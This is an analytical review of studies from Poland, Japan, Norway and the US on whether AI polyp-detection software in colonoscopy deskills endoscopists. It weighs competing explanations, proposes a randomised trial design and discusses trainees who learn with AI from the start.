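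A better test needs control doctors who have never had the AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports such a test at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. The researchers randomly chose 42 facilities to receive CADe devices and compared them with 97 that did not receive them. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and went from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

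The gain relative to the control facilities was about 4.9 points, and weakened controls cannot have produced it, so CADe has a real benefit, at least there. That is less than the eight points in the pooled trials, where weakened controls might still account for part of the effect, but so might other differences. The researchers knew which facilities had the devices but not which colonoscopies used them. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey used CADe in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The patients were mostly men, with a much higher ADR than in Poland.

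The American study does not show whether the doctors who received CADe became worse without it, and Dominitz and colleagues say that deskilling remains undetermined. But it had control facilities, which the Polish study lacked. The ADR at those facilities, which did not have AI, changed by less than one point over the same months. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for Poland in early 2022.

### How experts read the result

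Soon after publication, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in the article that The Hospitalist carried, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior" because of its size and its appearance in several centres and most doctors. By December their reply to the letters was more cautious. They called the work hypothesis-generating and said the field needed good clinical studies to determine whether the effect was genuine. The paper had already called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without exposure to AI, in random order.

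Most independent experts were closer to the later position. Bhuta found it hard to draw conclusions but called the result "certainly a signal". Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that the study was the first to present real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in colonoscopy. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, thought the work was solid but pointed out that it was a single study with major changes at the clinics halfway through. Zhou questioned how far the result applies to American doctors, whose target ADR is 35%. The overall rate without AI in the Polish study was 25.7%.

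Some of the commentary credits the AI with more than the study found. Tucker said that the AI still found more cancers overall, and Siddique said that it can raise the ADR when it is on. The ADR was higher with AI than on AI-off days in the same months, but the difference was not significant, and the ADR counts mainly precancerous growths. The claims don't hold when compared with the period before AI, when the doctors found more adenomas on their own than they later did with its help.

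Osmani questioned whether doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might instead have changed their habits in a way that affected their work when the AI was off. The number of examinations supports him. Each doctor performed an average of only 39 colonoscopies with AI in the later period, plus some that the researchers left out. The doctors also kept practising without it, performing a total of 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, again not counting those left out, compared with 795 in the earlier one.

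These doctors had therefore lost very little practice, so if AI did lower their ADR, it more likely did so by changing their attention or habits than by causing them to forget skills. Van de Sande and colleagues propose in their letter that doctors using AI may shift effort from watching for polyps to other parts of the examination.

Such an effect might also be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. A doctor who stopped using it altogether might recover. Pedersen's trial in Norway tested doctors after they no longer had AI and found no significant loss.

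## The Japanese and Norwegian studies that found no loss

Two other groups have measured how well endoscopists detect lesions without AI after a period of working with it, and neither saw a decline like the one in Poland. In Japan, doctors moved between rooms with and without computer-aided detection (CADe) for three years. In Norway, they worked without it, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori, the last author of the Polish paper, also co-authored the Norwegian paper and a conference report on the Japanese study. The conflicting results therefore don't come from rival groups, but they are also less independent than results from three unconnected teams.

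### Three years in Yokohama

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms had CADe, and the hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers excluded about 70% of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy, including those with known polyps or inflammatory bowel disease and those examined by novices.

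They then used propensity score matching, which pairs each patient from a CADe room with a similar patient from a room without it. According to the conference report, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), the matching accounted for age, sex, the reason for the colonoscopy and the quality of bowel preparation. This left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with CADe. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without.

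That gap shows only that the software helped while it was on. To look for deskilling, the researchers used cumulative-sum (CUSUM) analysis to check whether unaided detection changed over the three years. A CUSUM chart keeps a running score of successes and failures against a fixed standard. If the standard is an ADR of 25%, the score drops by 0.75 for each patient in whom the doctor finds an adenoma and rises by 0.25 for each patient in whom the doctor finds none. A doctor who finds adenomas in a quarter of patients ends up with the same score. One who finds them in 15 of 50 patients ends up 2.5 points lower, and one who finds them in 10 ends up 2.5 points higher. Lines on the chart mark where performance counts as acceptable or unacceptable. A small but steady difference that would be hard to see in any one month adds up to a visible slope.

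Okumura and colleagues tested the scores in blocks of 50 colonoscopies. They classed doctors whose ADR had been at least 25% before CADe arrived as high detectors, and the rest as low detectors. In colonoscopies without CADe, the high detectors' scores fell below the line for acceptable performance, which the researchers interpreted as faster learning. The low detectors' scores stayed between the two lines, and neither group got worse.

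This result counts against one explanation of the Polish finding, that doctors search less well without AI as long as they keep using it on other days. The Yokohama doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, for about twelve times as long as the Polish doctors, apparently without harm.

The large number of patients makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A CUSUM score compares doctors with a standard, not with their own past. If the standard were 25%, the score of a doctor whose ADR slipped from 40% to 34% would still fall, only more slowly. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 endoscopists, so each performed an average of only 44 of the matched unaided colonoscopies in three years, less than one block of 50. The curves therefore probably describe groups of doctors, and a group's curve can move simply because some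 members start doing a larger share of the colonoscopies.

Regression to the mean makes the low detectors' flat result slightly less reassuring than it looks, because some of them had probably just been unlucky before CADe arrived and should have improved without any help. The high detectors' result is slightly more reassuring, since some of them had probably been lucky and should have declined. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors naturally gain or lose skill over three years. Ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by AI, and there was no hospital without CADe for comparison.

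An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), nevertheless called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It acknowledged that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that the team included developers of the CADe system. But it misdescribed the Polish study, reporting that the fall came after CADe was withdrawn and was worst among less experienced doctors. The Polish doctors were all highly experienced and still used CADe on other days.

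### More cancers in the rooms without AI

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted a different pattern in the Japanese data. With CADe, doctors found more small adenomas but fewer dangerous, advanced growths. They suggested that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from advanced ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers confirmed the difference. High-grade adenomas, whose cells are the most abnormal, accounted for 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it (p = .009). Invasive cancers accounted for 1.8% without CADe and 0.7% with it (p = .001).

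These percentages appear to be shares of all the growths that doctors found, not shares of patients. The 16 cancers in the CADe group would be 0.7% of about 2,300 growths, and the 31 in the other group would be 1.8% of about 1,700. Since CADe turns up many extra small growths, the same number of cancers would be a smaller share of the total. The number of patients was the same in both groups, so the counts are easier to compare:

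| Found in 2,356 patients | With CADe | Without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 | 79 |
| Invasive cancers | 16 | 31 |

Counted this way, the difference in high-grade adenomas is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in cancers remains, but the evidence for it is weaker (p ≈ .04, assuming each cancer was in a different patient).

The researchers replied that these numbers were small and that the overall detection rate for advanced growths did not differ significantly (4.1% with CADe and 4.7% without). The cancers also averaged 20.6 mm across, a size doctors seldom need software to see, so the researchers thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching had missed.

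This is a reasonable answer, since it is hard to believe that frames on a screen made doctors overlook half of the two-centimetre cancers. But if the groups still differed enough after matching for one to have twice as many cancers, the patients examined early and late in the study could also have differed, and the claim that unaided detection held steady depends on their being similar. The researchers also suggested that the doctors may have worked well unaided because they had learned from CADe. They acknowledged that they could not separate this learning from the software's direct effects, because the doctors used both kinds of room throughout.

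### Taking the software away in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues made a more direct comparison at a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without CADe, then with it, and then without it again after its removal, aiming to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) and six were experienced (more than 1,000).

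The researchers did not use the ADR. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which the Norwegian endoscopy registry uses as a substitute. The doctor estimates the polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument of known dimensions, and no laboratory has to confirm what kind of polyp it is. The results were:

| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
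|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
| 6 experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

While CADe was on, it raised the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp by 43%, after adjustment for differences between patients, but it did not measurably help the experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues had expected both groups to improve with CADe and stay better after it was removed. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The odds ratio was 1.03 for the inexperienced doctors (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12).

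The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% in the inexperienced doctors' detection rate is misleading because they divided the work differently in each phase. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after CADe was removed, and they had found relatively few polyps from the start. The other four performed 420 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, and their rate hardly changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%. If all seven had kept their original shares of the work, the group's final rate would have been about 30%. The statistical model avoids most of this problem by allowing each doctor a different underlying rate, which helps explain why its odds ratio is only 1.03.

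The three doctors who examined few patients in the last phase found polyps in 10 of 56 (18%), compared with 74 of 299 (25%) at the start. That could be a loss of skill, but with so few patients it could easily be chance, so the trial provides very little evidence about these doctors. The question matters especially for trainees.

The inexperienced doctors' patients also changed. In the last phase they were older (median age 61, compared with 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15%, compared with 26%). Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in patients with that disease, so both changes should have raised the detection rate. The odds ratios for the last phase are adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients, because the researchers added other factors only if they came close to significance on their own. Full adjustment would probably lower the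 odds ratio of 1.03 somewhat.

The experienced doctors' patients were the same age in the first and last phases, but fewer in the last phase came for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer. Doctors found a polyp in about half of these follow-up patients, and the change in the reasons for colonoscopy alone would account for roughly half of the small drop from 28.3% to 27.2%.

Pedersen and colleagues also compared individual doctors, and counted six as deskilled, five as upskilled and two as unchanged. These labels are too strong, because no individual doctor's change was statistically significant. A nearly even split is about what chance would produce if nobody's skill had changed.

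The experienced doctors' result is evidence against a large loss. If their rate had fallen by six points, as the ADR did in Poland, a trial of this size would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting the drop. But a smaller loss is still possible. The lower end of the confidence interval is a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the upper end is a rise to about 31%.

### How far Norway and Poland disagree

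The Polish doctors were all experienced, so the fair comparison is with the six experienced Norwegians. The Norwegian interval, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes the Polish odds ratio of 0.69. However, the Polish figure is also an estimate, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so the Norwegian trial does not necessarily contradict the Polish study.

A better test compares the two estimates directly, allowing for the uncertainty in both. They differ by about 1.8 standard errors (p of about .07), just short of the usual threshold for significance. A true odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from 28% to 24%, would fit both studies. The results point in different directions, but chance could explain the difference.

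The true effects might also differ, partly because the studies measured different things. The Polish ADR counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure excluded those under 5 mm. Most of the extra adenomas that doctors find with CADe are small, and small adenomas may also be the first ones doctors overlook if they search less carefully. Doctors in both countries could have become worse at finding adenomas that small, and only the Polish study would have shown it. This would fit the Polish finding that the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. It would also make the loss less worrying for patients, since larger growths are closer to becoming cancer.

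The doctors' exposure to AI also differed, since the Polish doctors switched between days with and without CADe, while the Norwegian doctors used it for one long stretch and then stopped. If the Polish loss was temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, the Norwegian trial could have missed a similar one. The experienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average about four months after those with CADe, so the average for that phase could have hidden a dip in the first few weeks.

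But the Norwegians had much more experience with the software. Their experienced doctors each performed an average of 181 colonoscopies in the CADe phase, compared with about 39 for each Polish doctor, not counting those the researchers left out. If loss of skill builds up with use, it should have been greater in Norway. Anyone who proposes a temporary effect also has to explain why the Yokohama doctors, who alternated for three years, showed no decline. That explanation could still be right, because the Japanese analysis may have missed a modest loss, but so far the main argument for it is that it would reconcile the studies.

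The differences between the AI systems probably matter less. The Polish clinics used ENDO-AID, the Japanese hospital EndoBRAIN-EYE and the Norwegian clinics GI Genius, but Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of several manufacturers' systems that found only minor differences. How doctors used the systems may matter more. In Poland the software switched on and off automatically by date. Norwegian doctors had to activate it themselves, usually when they began to withdraw the tube, and some disliked its sound signal.

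The experienced Norwegians may also have kept their skills because they never relied on the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, and may not use it effectively. A doctor who ignores the frames on the screen should search in much the same way without them. In that case, the trial tested whether doctors lose skill after having CADe available, not after depending on it.

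This explanation distinguishes the two countries less clearly than it seems to, because the Polish experts did not clearly benefit either: their ADR with the AI on was lower than before they had it. Some good endoscopists do benefit, however. In the US study of veterans' hospitals, Dominitz and colleagues found that the gain from having CADe available did not depend on how many adenomas a doctor had found beforehand.

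The results could also have been affected because the doctors knew they were being studied. The Norwegian doctors had agreed to a trial of their own performance and may have searched especially carefully after losing the software. The Polish researchers collected their data afterwards from clinic records, so the doctors they studied had less reason to make a special effort on days without AI.

These explanations all assume that AI caused the fall in Poland. If the suspension of Polish screening caused it, by changing either the patients or the workload, the studies do not conflict. The Norwegian trial cannot show whether that happened, but it makes a large and lasting effect of AI on experienced doctors less likely. It provides much less evidence about small adenomas, or about how doctors search without AI on some days while still using it on others.

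### A trial that could settle the question

The American study had a randomly chosen comparison group, but Dominitz and colleagues did not measure doctors' unaided detection after exposure to CADe. The 35,399 later colonoscopies at the facilities with CADe include some that doctors performed without it, and the overall rise in detection would hide a decline in those procedures.

Other recent work leaves the same gap. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, measured unaided colonoscopies by doctors who had used CADe from the start of their training, so their results bear on never-skilling rather than deskilling. A 2026 review of five randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, concludes that research should prioritise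 the effect of such training on later unaided work. Sánchez reviewed AI in clinical work more broadly and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

In the crossover trial that Budzyń and colleagues proposed, doctors who start with AI may carry any loss of skill into the period without it, so that period would not show how they perform without prior exposure to AI. Using separate groups of doctors, one with AI and one without, would avoid this problem.

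In such a trial, several dozen clinics would first record their unaided ADR for some months. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of three arrangements:

- no CADe at any point;
- CADe on randomly chosen days, as in Poland;
- CADe for every colonoscopy for about a year, followed by its removal, as in Norway.

Clinics in the alternating group would also stop using CADe at the end of the year, to show whether any loss reversed. All the clinics would measure unaided ADR over the same months. If it fell equally everywhere, including at clinics that had never had CADe, the cause would be something other than AI. If it fell only at the alternating clinics and recovered after they stopped using CADe, the cause would more likely be a temporary change in attention or habit. If it stayed lower for months after they stopped, with no similar drop at the clinics without CADe, that would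 be good evidence of lasting deskilling.

The adenoma detection rate alone can't show whether doctors are missing more adenomas or seeing patients who have fewer. Researchers could run computer-aided detection silently during unaided colonoscopies, recording the boxes it draws around suspected polyps but hiding them from the doctor. Reviewers who didn't know which group the doctor was in could then count the polyps that were visible on the screen but that the doctor missed. Finding polyps that never came into view would require some patients to have a second colonoscopy immediately afterwards by another doctor.

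The trial should count adenomas by size, to find out whether any loss is confined to the smallest ones, and record withdrawal times and the reason for each colonoscopy. It should also include enough trainees that its last phase has more data than the Norwegian trial's did. Withholding CADe need not be unethical, since Budzyń and colleagues report that colonoscopy with AI and colonoscopy without it are both part of routine care.

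The main difficulty is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall relative to the clinics without CADe, a study would need about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies per group before the change and another 1,700 after it. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 7,000 per group in each period. The real numbers would be higher, because these estimates assume that every colonoscopy is independent, and patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Four Polish clinics could not have performed that many colonoscopies in a few months, but a large health system could. The 42 American facilities that received CADe had performed 71,594 colonoscopies before they began using it.

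## Lost skill, lowered attention or shifted effort

Even if a large trial proved that AI lowers doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR), it would not show how the doctors had changed. The rate could fall because they had become less able to find adenomas, which would be deskilling. It could also fall without deskilling, if they were as able as before but searched less carefully or put their effort into other parts of the examination.

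### What each explanation predicts

A doctor who has lost skill can search as carefully as ever and still overlook adenomas they would once have recognised. If their attention has dropped instead, they could still recognise the adenomas but try or look less.

Van de Sande and colleagues proposed the idea of shifted effort, which they call "skill reallocation", in their letter about the Polish study. When a tool reliably does part of a task, they argue, clinicians practise that part less and attend more to others. An endoscopist with computer-aided detection (CADe) might watch each frame of the video less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish this gradual change from the momentary lapse of automation bias. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors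 need when the tool is missing or wrong.

Their definition combines less practice with redirected attention. Less practice is a possible cause of lost skill, so it is clearer to keep "shifted effort" for the redirected attention alone. The explanations then make different predictions:

| | Lost skill | Lowered attention | Shifted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Gradual, and faster with less practice | Possible within days or weeks | Possible within days or weeks |
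| Recovery | Needs practice or retraining | Quick, once the routine or motivation changes | Quick, once doctors turn back to searching |
| Eye movements | Eyes rest on an adenoma that the doctor fails to recognise | Eyes cover less of the screen or jump past adenomas | Eyes stay active but spend more time on other things |
| Reward for finding adenomas | Little effect | Detection recovers | Detection recovers, but other work may suffer |

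The predictions about eye movements concern adenomas that reach the screen. Doctors can still fail to recognise these, as *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* notes. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* reports that people need an estimated 100 to 400 milliseconds to perceive what they are looking at, so a doctor can miss a small adenoma if their gaze jumps across it. If a doctor looks at an adenoma for a full second without reacting, the problem is more likely to be recognition.

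Eye movements alone can't show whether doctors have lost skill or are trying less, because scanning the screen is itself a skill, and experts scan differently from novices. A doctor who had lost that skill might scan like one who wasn't trying. A better test is to reward doctors for finding adenomas. If they find as many as before when the reward is large enough, they still have the ability.

### The speed of the Polish fall

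If AI caused the fall in Poland, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. The ADR dropped within about three months, while the doctors were still doing about half their colonoscopies without AI. Even with no practice at all, the trainees in Tatel's meta-analysis took more than six months to lose half the accuracy they had gained. Doctors with decades of experience should lose skill much more slowly.

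A skill can be lost when a new habit displaces it, as well as through disuse. Doctors who work with CADe might learn to wait for a frame to appear, and this habit might displace their old way of scanning the bowel. But if they could return to the old way by deciding to, they would still have the skill, and only their attention would have changed.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that the study's other results are hard to reconcile with lost skill, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This argument is weak, since the drop in adenomas per colonoscopy only narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas are mostly larger and easier to see, so they would probably be the last growths doctors began to miss, whether the doctors had become worse at recognising growths or were looking less carefully.

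Effort could also shift quickly, and Van de Sande and colleagues write that the Polish study shows this already happening. But the study has almost no data on the other parts of the task. Their main example is doctors putting more effort into exposing the bowel wall. That should bring more adenomas onto the screen, where CADe could mark them, so the doctors' ADR with AI on should have been higher than before they had it, but it was lower. Doctors might instead have shifted effort to judging growths or planning treatment, which the ADR does not measure. Henry and East suggested a more harmful shift in Yokohama, from advanced growths to trivial ones, but advanced adenomas did not become rarer in the Polish data.

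### The Polish researchers' own explanation

Lowered attention fits the speed of the fall best. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which doctors lose motivation and focus when they work without AI. They measured neither motivation nor focus, and the reference they give is a 2023 paper by Ahmad and colleagues on AI in education.

In The Hospitalist, Rajiv Bhuta reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. Doctors miss a polyp either because they don't expose or clean the bowel wall, or because they don't notice or recognise the polyp on the screen. Bhuta infers that AI could make doctors worse at detecting polyps only by conditioning them to pay less attention, as a driver might in a self-driving car. But a doctor can look straight at a flat, pale growth and not recognise it, so this argument does not rule out lost skill.

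Less thorough looking could plausibly explain a six-point fall in the ADR, since guiding doctors' eyes raised it by 14 points in one randomised trial. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes how an eye tracker on the screen followed the gaze of 18 endoscopists while the system guided them towards the outer parts of the picture. The ADR was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without, although the doctors spent about the same time looking (8.4 and 8.0 minutes). They knew when they had guidance, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

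The researchers' explanation accounts less well for the low ADR on AI-on days. It would fit better if doctors had searched less carefully on those days, expecting the software to catch what they missed, and had carried the habit over to AI-off days. But the Yokohama result is evidence against such a habit.

### Where people look when they have or expect help

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments in support of their explanation. In one, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 10 novices and 11 experienced people. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each. In the other 12, the software marked only normal tissue. Everyone watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. They knew in advance whether CADe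 would be on. The researchers had usable eye-tracking data from 17 of the 21. The median results were:

| | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time taken to react to a polyp | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| False identifications of a polyp | 4 | 6 |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all videos | 248.9 cm | 232.7 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, videos without polyps | 369.0 cm | 329.8 cm |

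With CADe, viewers' eyes travelled about 7% less overall and 11% less in the videos without polyps. Troya and colleagues suggest that viewers were searching less and waiting for a frame to appear. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that endoscopists with AI are looking for the AI's markings instead of polyps.

Viewers' eyes may also have travelled a shorter distance because they stopped to inspect false frames. Viewers spent about 44% of the time that a false frame was on the screen looking at it. If so, their effort shifted from searching to checking the software's suggestions. That would also help explain why they reacted no faster with CADe, even though the software typically marked a polyp in 1.16 seconds.

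The experiment provides little evidence about detection, since viewers found nearly every polyp either way. They were also watching videos, not steering a colonoscope. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection (Discovery System)*, now completed, was designed to examine the same question by studying gaze during live colonoscopies on 52 patients.

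The other experiment was about breast screening, where a reader may search an X-ray first alone and then with the computer's prompts. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested whether people search less thoroughly the first time if they expect prompts later. Fifty-two people searched 100 artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, a possible sign of cancer, both when they expected prompts afterwards and when they did not. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 of them.

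When people expected prompts, they covered significantly less of the image before the prompts appeared (p < .001). They then found more of the clusters that the computer marked. Despite their less thorough search, they did not find significantly fewer of the clusters that it did not mark (p = .38).

The participants in this experiment were not expert readers, and when they expected AI support they looked at less of the image but did not find fewer clusters. Budzyń and colleagues, however, describe the experiment as showing that physicians' detection ability fell significantly when they expected AI support.

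Both experiments are evidence that people look less when they have help or expect it soon, much as pilots' thoughts wandered more with the autopilot on. But a Polish doctor working on a day when the AI was off had no help and could expect none during that examination. Lowered attention can therefore explain the fall in unaided detection only if it continues after the help is gone.

### Giving up sooner after the AI has gone

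Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether effort stays lower after people lose access to AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems and could skip any of them. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone.

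The second experiment added a short test beforehand. It also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the AI. The third used reading comprehension. The results on the last three problems were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
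| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in every experiment. It also skipped more, but not significantly so in the second (p = .24).

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI's help made it easy to solve three. The analysis left out only six of 191 people in the AI group but 43 of 163 in the control group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. The second experiment excluded people based on the test they took beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six.

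People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so these results show that unaided performance can drop without skill decay, but not that reduced effort explains the whole drop. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and the extra skips make up about half of the shortfall in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers. These could reflect less care, or they could reflect less practice, since the control group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided.

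In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People in that group who reported not using the AI solved 89%, more than the control group, so some of the difference may be due to existing differences between people who ask for answers and those who don't.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. Budzyń and colleagues assume something similar about doctors. But the participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and they knew there was no penalty for mistakes, so they lost nothing by giving up, whereas a doctor has a patient to protect. Paying some participants for each correct final answer would have tested whether an incentive restores performance. The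 researchers also tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so it is not known whether the effect would last until the next day, as it would have to if it were to explain the results in Poland.

Other experiments have not found the same harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that using AI made people perform worse in a follow-up exercise immediately afterwards, and less educated people kept some of their gains. But this was a weaker test, because the follow-up did not require a new task using the same skills. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that over several weeks of AI help with judging news, people became worse at identifying fake items on their own but no worse at identifying real ones. A general loss of effort does not easily explain that difference.

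### Why people may not notice their own decline

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI could weaken experts' skills without their knowing. Earlier research found that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones, and AI takes over more cognitive work than an autopilot does. Macnamara and colleagues infer that frequent use will probably cause skill decay. They distinguish this decay from complacency, which they say ends when the machine is gone. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, people gave up more readily even after losing the AI, which complicates that distinction.

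A surgeon who uses AI, unlike one who has stopped work, still performs operations that go well. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that the surgeon may take this as proof of undiminished skill without considering how the same operations would go unaided. A radiologist could likewise keep reading scans successfully with AI while becoming worse at spotting subtle abnormalities alone.

This was a theoretical paper, and Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument:

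- **AI weakens experts' skill.** The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this, and they disagree.
- **Good results with AI hide weaker unaided ability.** *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this for logic puzzles. People who chose to use AI solved 3.42 items a minute when they later worked alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not used it. Their results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it.
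- **People overrate their own unaided performance.** In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had previously had AI rated their success in an unaided round higher than the comparison group did, but they had not reliably done better.

None of these experiments tested whether experts who had lost a skill had noticed the loss. In a direct test, endoscopists would estimate their unaided ADR before and after a period with CADe, and researchers would compare the estimates with the true figures. Pilots in Gillen's study also overrated their flying, so people can make this kind of mistake without AI.

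Endoscopists could miss a decline even if they judged themselves fairly, because they rarely find out about the adenomas they overlook. Their own records would not help much either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a doctor would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it, which is more than all 19 Polish doctors performed together.

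### Different causes need different remedies

If doctors are looking less carefully, a change of routine might restore their detection rate quickly. The gaze-guidance trial suggests that they can find many more adenomas without relearning what an adenoma looks like. If they have instead lost the ability to recognise some growths, they will need practice or retraining, preferably with feedback on what they missed.

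Shifted effort may not need correcting. If a doctor misses a few tiny adenomas without AI but exposes more of the bowel and makes better decisions about large growths, patients could be better off. They probably aren't better off if the effort goes into checking frames the AI flagged by mistake. A hospital can't tell which is happening from the adenoma detection rate alone.

Misidentifying the cause could waste effort or give false reassurance. Extra unaided sessions would do little for doctors who have the skill but don't apply it. A supervised test could miss the problem, because doctors who usually search carelessly may take more care while someone is watching. They would pass, but their patients would still be at risk during routine work.

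Measuring how long doctors take to recover would help separate the causes. Gan and Gan propose following teams whose errors researchers can check independently, measuring their expertise before they get the tool, and then tracking their reliance on it, their practice and their recovery time. They warn against relying on real outages alone, because a difficult task or a change to the system could cause both the outage and the poor performance. A planned withdrawal of CADe would avoid that problem.

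## Skills never learned: trainees who start with AI

A trainee who has used computer-aided detection (CADe) since their first colonoscopy has no earlier unaided performance that researchers could measure or that the trainee could lose. Casner and colleagues expected pilots' hand-eye skills to last only if the pilots had first learned them well. In never-skilling, learners don't meet that condition because a machine has done part of the work from the start.

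### Two doctors with the same score

Suppose two endoscopists each find adenomas in 25% of patients when they work without AI. One trained without it and used to find them in 35%, but declined after years of using CADe. The other trained with CADe and has never done better than 25% alone, but would have reached 35% with conventional training. The first is deskilled and the second is never-skilled, but their patients are equally at risk when the software is off.

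The first doctor will probably recover sooner, because people usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. The second doctor never learned the skill and needs the original training. The first doctor can also see from old records that 25% is low for them, while the second may assume it is their normal level.

Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran make the same distinction in an opinion article summarised by the news site AInauten. They argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason can recover, but one who never learned may not. The research on relearning supports this only indirectly, because it involved typing, flying and laboratory tasks. A study by van Doorn and colleagues, cited by Orzeszko and colleagues, offers some evidence that late learning is rare among endoscopists. Trainees with low adenoma detection rates (ADRs) seldom improved after their training ended.

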